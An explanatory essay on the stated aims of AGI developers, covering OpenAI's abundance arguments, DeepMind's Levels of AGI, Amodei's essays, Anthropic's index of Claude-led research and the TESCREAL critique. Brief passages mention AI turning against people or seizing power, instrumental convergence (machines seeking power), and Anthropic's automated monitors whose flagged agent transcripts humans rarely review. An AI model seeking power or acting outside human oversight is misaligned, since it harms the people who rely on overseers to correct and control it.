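Altman's main argument for superintelligence is that a shortage of ideas, and of the energy to carry them out, has always limited human progress. With plenty of both, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". In *The Gentle Singularity* he writes that progress would be far faster if AI let us do a decade's research in a year or a month, and that robots able to build other robots are not far off. He expects the price of intelligence to fall toward the price of electricity as machines take over building data centres. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

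Even if thinking became cheap, research would still have to wait for experiments, the bottleneck that Thorstad stresses. The condition about good governance also matters a lot, because in many past cases abundance did not reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI also argues that AI will help ordinary people. Altman and Pachocki compare it to electricity, which spread unevenly through rural America but eventually relieved families of hauling water and washing by hand. A personal AGI could help someone understand a medical bill, start a small business or care for an ageing parent. These uses are attractive, but good assistants already do some of these things, so the argument better supports making present systems cheaper and more reliable than building minds far beyond the human range.

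Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. He writes that AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and that only powerful, aligned systems will be able to protect infrastructure and respond to rogue agents in time. This argument would persuade someone who doubts the promises of abundance. But the danger comes partly from the progress of companies like OpenAI, so each new model that defends against the last generation also creates a need for further defence. He accepts that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

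### Objections and OpenAI's answers

Many critics find the goal too vague to hold anyone to. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* argues that a plan to give everyone a personal AGI assumes everyone agrees on what AGI would look like. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026), a note on OpenAI's post of the same name, suggests that recursive self-improvement is the company's "new AGI". Other critics treat AGI as little more than a marketing term.

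OpenAI's best answer is the one it gave in 2023, that intelligence is a continuum. If so, nothing special happens when a system becomes AGI, and an exact threshold matters less than the dangers of each new system. This is a reasonable view of the technology, but a promise in the Charter and payments under the Microsoft contract both depended on AGI, so both needed a threshold. The companies removed AGI from the payment terms, while the promise is still in the Charter and is as hard to apply as before.

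Another complaint is that OpenAI's ideals serve its business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that the 2026 principles also justify the company's commercial decisions, and that they were probably in part a response to criticism of its deal with the Pentagon. Altman writes that much of what looks odd about OpenAI, such as buying huge amounts of computing power despite relatively small revenue, comes from its belief in universal prosperity. But a firm that only wanted to dominate a growing market might buy the same computers, so the purchases don't establish OpenAI's motives.

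A limit on OpenAI's profits would be better evidence. In 2023 OpenAI cited a cap on investors' returns as a safeguard against taking dangerous risks for money, but its reorganisation in October 2025 replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. In its favour, OpenAI can point to its 2026 pause in training, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The most serious objection is that superintelligence could concentrate power, because whoever controls a system that can do the work of a large corporation may need few other people. OpenAI shares this concern. Altman says a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way would be much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. The company's remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI.

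However, giving the public access to AI does not necessarily spread control over it. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison reproduces from the Musk v. Altman court case, Altman proposed releasing a free language model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a competitor did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

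Having a personal AGI would not let someone decide how OpenAI trains the next one. Altman says that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone, and that democratic processes should play a part. In 2023 the company admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In 2026 it asked for mandatory reporting, outside auditors and an international organisation able to slow development, but it has not said how the people who use its systems would get a vote.

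## Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, give scientific progress much more weight than OpenAI, which lists it as one of its three goals. Both did neuroscience research before running AI companies, and both present superhuman AI mainly as a way to cure diseases and speed up discovery.

### DeepMind's two steps

Hassabis and his co-founders described DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The first step makes sense if intelligence is a single general ability, as Legg's formula implies. The second assumes that a lack of intelligence is the obstacle to solving most other problems. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

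Hassabis still describes the purpose in much the same way. In April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps in about a decade. That June he told *Wired* that solving "root-node problems", such as disease and energy supply, would make it possible to solve many others. If AGI solved the root-node problems, he expected an era of "radical abundance" in which people would live longer and travel to the stars.

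### Levels of AGI

DeepMind researchers, including Legg, have tried to define the first step more exactly. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a good definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious. It should cover mental tasks but not require physical ones, and it should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

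"Levels of AGI" places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. The paper's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | A website that passes tasks to human workers |
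| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

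Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence. They suggest it might also have abilities no human has, such as talking with animals. The top level has no upper limit, so a machine that barely beats the best person at each task belongs in the same cell as one that is far more capable. The grid therefore cannot measure progress once a machine reaches that level.

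"Levels of AGI" ranks autonomy separately from capability. At the lowest level that uses AI, people fully control it as a tool. At higher levels, AI acts as a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or an agent that acts by itself. Better systems make the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one. The future role of humans is therefore partly a design decision, whereas Sutton considers it inevitable that AI will succeed humans. However, as Vinge warned, competition could make it hard to stick to a lower level.

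### Where a 2026 model would go

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because the rating depends on the level a system reaches on most tasks. The chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging by this standard.

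A strong 2026 model is harder to classify because nobody has settled what counts as "most tasks". Suppose a model reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85 tasks out of 100, and the 90th percentile on 60 of them. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if "most" means nine-tenths. Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, and proposed no benchmark.

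A model's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. A model might translate into Portuguese better than 95 per cent of all adults but worse than most people who speak the language. Morris and colleagues would compare it with Portuguese speakers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind framework, proposes comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

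They would test ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and report the percentage of people a system beats on each one. A system above the median on all ten could match at least half the people tested on every faculty. So far they have drawn these profiles only for hypothetical systems, because there are few good tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

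*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a rival scale, defining AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, and their greatest weaknesses included storing new information over the long term. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger. On Google DeepMind's scale, the best 2026 models are probably Expert or better at programming and mathematics, and close to Competent or above it across most other desk work. Their limited ability to keep learning on the job is likely to hold down their overall rating.

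Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who himself works at DeepMind, also object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system that can do thirty kinds of work and one that can do three thousand would both count as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many and how varied the tasks are. Burnell and colleagues' profiles partly answer the objection, because they show where a system is weak instead of labelling it narrow or general. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris acknowledged that AGI "is often a very controversial concept".

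### AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known contribution to science is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures turns clues like this into a three-dimensional shape. In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in a competition to predict structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

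DeepMind has since extended the work with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, uses such methods to look for medicines.

Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI. It cannot write an email or plan an experiment, so DeepMind achieved its most celebrated success at solving other problems without first solving intelligence. Someone who wanted only better protein predictions would have had no reason to fund AGI research.

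DeepMind's defenders can answer that protein folding was an unusually convenient problem. Biologists had spent decades collecting the 170,000 structures, and a competition provided a clear measure of success. Most diseases have no comparable data or measure. A general system might work out which data to collect and how, which AlphaFold cannot do. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, is a step in this direction. It uses Google's general-purpose Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. But it also needs a problem whose solutions a computer can check, and a computer cannot check whether a drug works in people.

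### A country of geniuses

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He made his fullest case for the benefits of AI in an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term "AGI", which he finds imprecise and weighed down by hype, and writes instead of "powerful AI". He means a system, probably similar to present language models, with these properties:

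- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving people instructions and directing experiments.
- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks on a task, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment.
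- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which can cooperate or do separate jobs.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies working at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 50 million people. In 2024 he thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer.

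The essay covers the five to ten years after that. Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments would still take time. He also rejects the opposite view, that extra intelligence would add very little.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence, and lists five things that can limit what it achieves:

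1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are inherently unpredictable.
4. People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits that they are slow to change.
5. Physical laws are absolute.

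A weather forecast illustrates the third limit. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is a million times its starting size. That takes about 20 days, since 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million. A far more intelligent forecaster who made the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate would gain only about 10 more days.

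Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools such as CRISPR gene editing, happen about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would give biologists 50 to 100 years' worth of them in five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

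Whether that is plausible depends on how much of the work is waiting. A drug project might last 12 years, with nine spent on thinking, planning and paperwork and three on waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI did the first part a hundred times faster, the project would still take about 3.1 years, which is only four times faster. Making it ten times faster would also require cutting the waiting to about a year. Amodei expects this to be possible for very effective drugs, because small trials can detect a large effect. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in about nine months. Treatments for ageing are harder to test quickly because its effects take decades to appear, but he hopes that reliable early signs will let researchers test them sooner.

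Running more projects at once can also speed up a field, though it does not shorten any one project. Amodei's argument therefore depends on most major discoveries being independent of one another, which he thinks they are. He also gives three reasons to believe that the scarce resource is talent. First, the same few people often make several of these discoveries. Second, many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Third, successful projects often started small and poorly funded.

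None of these reasons is conclusive. Someone who makes one famous discovery gets better equipment and students, which helps them make another. The CRISPR delay may partly reflect how long it took to learn how the bacterial system worked, which required experiments. Amodei's framework is more convincing than his tenfold figure, which he presents as a guess.

### Transhumanist aims in other words

Amodei expects the compressed century to bring cures for most cancers and mental illnesses, and to double the human lifespan to 150 years. He considers this doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which does not slow ageing, but notes that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks that once people live to 150, medicine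 might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want.

He also hopes for "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction and can choose what they want to become. Transhumanists call a similar idea morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body. He thinks AI-assisted neuroscience could improve everyone's mental abilities and make moments of joy or insight more common. He considers mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but unlikely in the five to ten years he discusses.

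More's Extropians would have recognised most of this list, but Amodei avoids their vocabulary. He writes that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take the claims less seriously, brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, and can read "like a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He also thinks it is dangerous for company leaders to see themselves as prophets or to treat technological goals in religious terms.

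This is partly a matter of presentation, since a life of 150 years is equally radical under any name. But the substance also differs, because Amodei wants people to be healthier, freer and longer-lived, and does not call for a machine successor or for humans to merge with AI. He is less definite about who would be in charge. He takes his example of good values from Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society run largely by machines far more intelligent than its human citizens.

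He has no firm answer on work either. He expects people to find meaning in relationships and in difficult projects they choose for themselves, much as people enjoy chess even though computers play it better. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so cheap and effective that the present economy will no longer make sense. He suggests that a universal income might be part of the solution and also mentions an economy of AI systems that gives resources to humans, but he admits that every such scheme has many possible problems.

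### The Adolescence of Technology

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a longer and darker essay. It keeps his 2024 definition of powerful AI, so the benefits and the dangers come from the same machine. In a passage that the blogger skybrian quotes in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. He warns that these minds might turn against people, that someone might use them to cause mass destruction or seize power, and that they could upend the economy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

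He also wrote that AI was already helping to build better AI. Lockwood quotes him as saying that this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next without human help. In a 2024 footnote, he had played the loop down. He expected it to make AI smarter quickly, but thought that factors other than intelligence, such as the pace of experiments, would limit its effect on the rest of science.

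The footnote leaves a gap in the earlier essay. If AI keeps improving itself, there is no obvious reason for it to stay near the level of a Nobel Prize winner for the five to ten years Amodei describes. He sets no upper limit on intelligence, only on what it can achieve in a given time. That is a reasonable answer for biology, where progress depends on living cells. It is much less reassuring about computer attacks or persuasion, where results come back in seconds or minutes, so the same limits might do little to slow them down.

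Zvi Mowshowitz gave Amodei's essay a mixed review in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought it was consistent with what Amodei had said before and a good introduction for readers who know the basics but have not thought much about the risks.

### Claude's share of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development done by its own model, Claude. The index rates work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI has no part in the work at AL0. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use on its own.

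Suppose a team wants to know whether new training data improves a model. At AL3 a researcher would divide the job into steps and check Claude's work on each. At AL4 the researcher would ask the question, and Claude would plan the test, write the code, run it and report back.

Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in its AI R&D work, based on internal records that included Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the collaborating level or above (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so Claude only collaborated in about two-thirds of it. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area.

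These figures show who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude's 26 per cent were a share of the time spent, and that time fell to zero with nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, which illustrates Amodei's point about marginal returns. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck there.

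The method is better than the staff survey that Anthropic relied on, in part, for its February 2026 report on the dangers of automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Work records avoid some of those problems. But a model that rates the work of a similar model may miss the same errors, and outsiders have not been able to repeat the measurement. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

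According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. In one sample week, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing for safety, or about 12 per cent counting only AI-driven research.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses its models to build their successors. Amodei could justify this on medical grounds, since the "country of geniuses" has to exist before it can do biology, and better models would help every science at once. The argument resembles DeepMind's two steps. It also means the medical benefits come after the stage Amodei considers most dangerous.

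### The disputed enzymes

Anthropic has also opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco. On 23 September 2026 it announced that Claude had found an unusual system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei called the finding a "Claude-led discovery" and said it might be a new way to edit genes.

Anthropic's scientists told the AI agents to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 and then the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The find attracted attention because CRISPR systems also have repeated DNA. Anthropic named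 the system ART, and its scientists carried out the laboratory experiments.

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, but claimed to have discovered the pattern and its possible meaning. The biochemist Aaron Engelhart, who was not involved in the work, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

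A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had not yet published its findings but had shared some important results with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

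Nobody has shown that Anthropic used Mestre's work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Claude's agents are supposed to have found for themselves. This makes an independent discovery more plausible, because two groups that study the same data may well notice the same pattern. But Anthropic did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much those instructions guided the search. The organisers of AlphaFold's 2020 test avoided this problem by keeping the answers secret.

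If Claude did find the pattern independently, the episode fits Amodei's account of marginal returns quite well. Anthropic says that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and that its agents, working in parallel, did it in less than a day, using about 20,000 agent-hours. The next stage is finding out what the enzymes do, which requires growing viruses and bacteria at their usual speed. The episode therefore supports his claim that AI can speed up the search for ideas, but it provides little evidence about his tenfold rate for major discoveries, since a small human group had apparently already found the pattern and nobody knows whether it is important.

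### Objections to both companies

Many biologists have long doubted that clever analysis can do much for their field, because the data are noisy and incomplete. Amodei says they often sum this up as "garbage in, garbage out". He answers that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, so it could produce better data. That would meet the objection if such a system existed. Hassabis's forecast for the end of disease is harder to defend, because even a very good drug has to go through trials and then reach patients in every country.

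Both companies also have commercial reasons to promise cures. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic is expected to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the ART announcement, so such claims can affect share prices before other scientists have checked them. Amodei said little about AI's benefits before 2024, partly, he explained, because he feared sounding like a propagandist. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "profound progress" on ancient diseases was possible in the near future.

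Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In 2024, Amodei responded to this sort of criticism by arguing that market forces make the basic technology and many of its benefits seem inevitable, but that people can still greatly reduce the risks. If so, other companies would deliver those benefits without Anthropic, which can justify its existence only by making the technology safer. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

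A slowdown would delay AI's medical benefits. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, and Amodei thinks AI could prevent 95 per cent of those deaths, so a year's delay might lead to about 9.5 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more of them than it killed, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year from any cause, the threshold would be about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is real and that a year of extra safety work would reduce it should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that rivals would use the year to catch up, should not.

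## The argument that AGI's aims descend from eugenics

Amodei expects powerful AI to cure most diseases and also thinks it could endanger everyone. In an April 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres argue that such hopes and fears both come from a family of beliefs that descends from eugenics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

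Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres spent years in the movement now called longtermism, and left partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent. In the Truthdig conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had wanted to write about eugenics and AGI, but the same people kept turning up in one movement after another. Torres proposed an acronym so that the two of them would not have to list every movement each time.

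### Seven ideologies

The acronym is TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all". Its letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared.

| Ideology | Central belief | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Huxley's 1957 essay, then a movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality should expand without limit | *Extropy* magazine, from 1988 |
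| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity | A word that an Extropian coined in 1991 |
| Cosmism | Minds beyond the human should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Goertzel's 2010 manifesto, in its modern form |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to problems such as AI | Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, from 2009 |
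| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | Oxford, around 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | The effective altruism movement, in the 2010s |

Torres gives two definitions of a "TESCREAList" in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. One is a person who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle, and the other is anyone linked to more than one of them. A doctor who gives to malaria charities on effective altruists' advice and reads LessWrong would fit only the looser definition. That definition makes it much easier to show that TESCREALists are common, but much harder to show that they share a dream of posthuman life.

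### The argument in five steps

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, which draws on the movements' own writings, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics. The argument runs as follows:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies grew out of it or became closely bound up with it. Some of the old discriminatory attitudes survived.
2. The same people belong to several of the movements, and their money helped start the companies that pursue AGI.
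3. The movements share a promise of paradise through AGI and a fear of extinction from it. Both give people a reason to build it, provided the right people are in charge.
4. The pursuit of AGI is already harming workers, the environment and marginalised groups.
5. Researchers should therefore build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" that engineers can test for a stated purpose.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these beliefs. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes their claim that the ideas motivate "much of" the goal of building AGI. Torres made a stronger claim in Truthdig, that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside this framework.

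### From eugenics to transhumanism

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California's forced sterilisations, carried out from 1909 to 1979, served as a model for Nazi Germany, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an unofficial guide to the paper.

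Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They say a second wave began with genetic engineering, which might improve people within one generation. Torres includes transhumanism in this wave, under the name "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choice to individuals instead of the state.

Huxley's career is strong evidence of a connection. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and the University of Fribourg describes him as an unwavering promoter of eugenics even after the Second World War. In 1962 he was a leading figure at a London symposium on how biology might enhance or destroy human life.

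The historian Ingrid Dunér, who studied Huxley's papers, supports part of the claim. Dunér regards transhumanism as a striking example of what the historian Nathaniel Comfort calls the "eugenic impulse", a lasting wish both to relieve suffering and to perfect people. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child whose heredity they had chosen. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy.

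But Dunér also writes that it would be "wrongful" to equate transhumanism with early twentieth-century eugenics. As early as 1926, Huxley called it a travesty to associate eugenics with "eugenic policemen", and his later version was not based on race. The Extropians rejected central control altogether. Dunér agrees with another scholar that the broader trends would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the word "transhumanism". So the old and new movements share an aim, but the modern one did not necessarily get it from Huxley.

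Gebru and Torres have weaker evidence for extending this lineage to AGI. The Dartmouth proposal came two years before Huxley's essay and did not discuss improving people, and Good's argument concerned the design of machines. Gebru's strongest example is Goertzel, who wanted "transhuman AGI". She told Truthdig that she had not known what cosmism was until she studied him, and that the link to eugenics then seemed direct. The link may be fairly direct for Goertzel, but not for Wang.

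Making a machine also differs from breeding people, since nobody has to decide who may have children. One can still call AGI eugenic in the broad sense of trying to create a superior being, but the word gets most of its moral force from sterilisation and murder, which that sense does not involve. The historian Diane Paul, whom Dunér cites, observes that to call a practice eugenics today is to denounce it, so both supporters and opponents of human enhancement tend to emphasise the brutality of the old state programmes.

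Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes persist. Bostrom wrote on the Extropian mailing list that Black people were more stupid than white people. When the email resurfaced, he apologised for its racial slur but, Truthdig reports, did not withdraw the claim. His list of existential risks also included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a trial scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ of 100.

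These examples show that some prominent people held such views and that at least one organisation considered acting on a similar idea. They do not establish Gebru and Torres's claim that the views are "pervasive". Establishing that would require sampling members and comparing them with, for instance, other academics or software engineers of the same age.

### People and money

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the movements helped found the AGI companies. Hassabis secured Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel had also given the institute more than $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist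 later imprisoned for fraud.

The amounts now invested in AGI companies suggest other motives. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies no less integral to the race. That would be hard to prove even with full access to the companies' records, because an executive can sincerely hold both motives. The bundle probably explains why people founded companies to build AGI when it promised little revenue. It explains less about why investors keep funding them now that customers pay for the products.

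It is also unclear how many AI researchers believe in the bundle. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, asked Torres this and, in *TESCREALism*, planned a follow-up poll of the magazine's readers and veterans of transhumanist culture, but we would learn little from them about AI researchers in general. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would match people and how dangerous that might be, but did not ask whether they were transhumanists.

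In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument, central to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. This is indirect evidence from a small sample, but it suggests that many specialists work on AI without knowing these movements' best-known ideas. Gebru and Torres can answer that their claim concerns the people who set the goals and pay for the work, since a founder can steer a company toward AGI even if most of its engineers only want an interesting job.

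### Whether the bundle is one thing

The writer Ozy Brennan agreed in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (June 2024) that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both think human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who appear to disagree about everything but would both seem to a medieval peasant like believers in elections and free speech.

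Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the shared assumptions of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. To extend Brennan's comparison, a person who supports elections does not necessarily accept everything in the Republican platform. The looser definition of a TESCREAList encourages this mistake because it gives anyone linked to two of the movements a label that suggests all seven.

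James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh object more strongly. Their 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, responded to Torres's articles before the full paper appeared. They argue that critics treat a complicated set of movements as one reactionary plot by a Silicon Valley elite. They concede that the philosophies have flaws, but want the political left to correct those flaws and offer its own vision of a technological future.

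Some transhumanists are left-wing. Dunér notes that some of these favour public health regulation, national health insurance and efforts to keep people roughly equal as they enhance themselves. Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism* is a conversation with Luis Arroyo, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America and vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party. Hughes and Sennesh were still defending left-wing transhumanism in Bungacast's podcast interview *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), whose topics included the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

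The accusation of conspiracy theory goes too far. Torres compares the movements to neighbouring suburbs that have grown together, which does not require a plot, and many of the links are public. A left-wing tradition does not rule out a eugenic one either. The left-wing geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller both continued to argue for eugenics after the Second World War. Hughes and Sennesh have a good case that transhumanism need not be reactionary, but that does not settle where it came from.

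### Does the origin matter?

A belief can have an ugly origin and still be true. Galton worked out the idea of correlation, a basic tool of statistics, partly through his studies of heredity, but that doesn't make a drug trial that uses correlation wrong. Similarly, whether a superintelligent machine could cure cancer or kill everyone doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. Rejecting AGI only because of its origins would be what logicians call the genetic fallacy.

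Gebru and Torres point to present harms as well as history, and history can itself be a reason for suspicion. If a company ranked job applicants by a measure that eugenicists had designed to rank races, the measure's origin would be a good reason to check whether it still favoured the same people, but the company would need current data to find out. Similarly, the history of AGI's aims is a reason to examine who benefits from particular systems and who has a say in them, but the answers cannot be inferred from that history.

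### Future people and present harms

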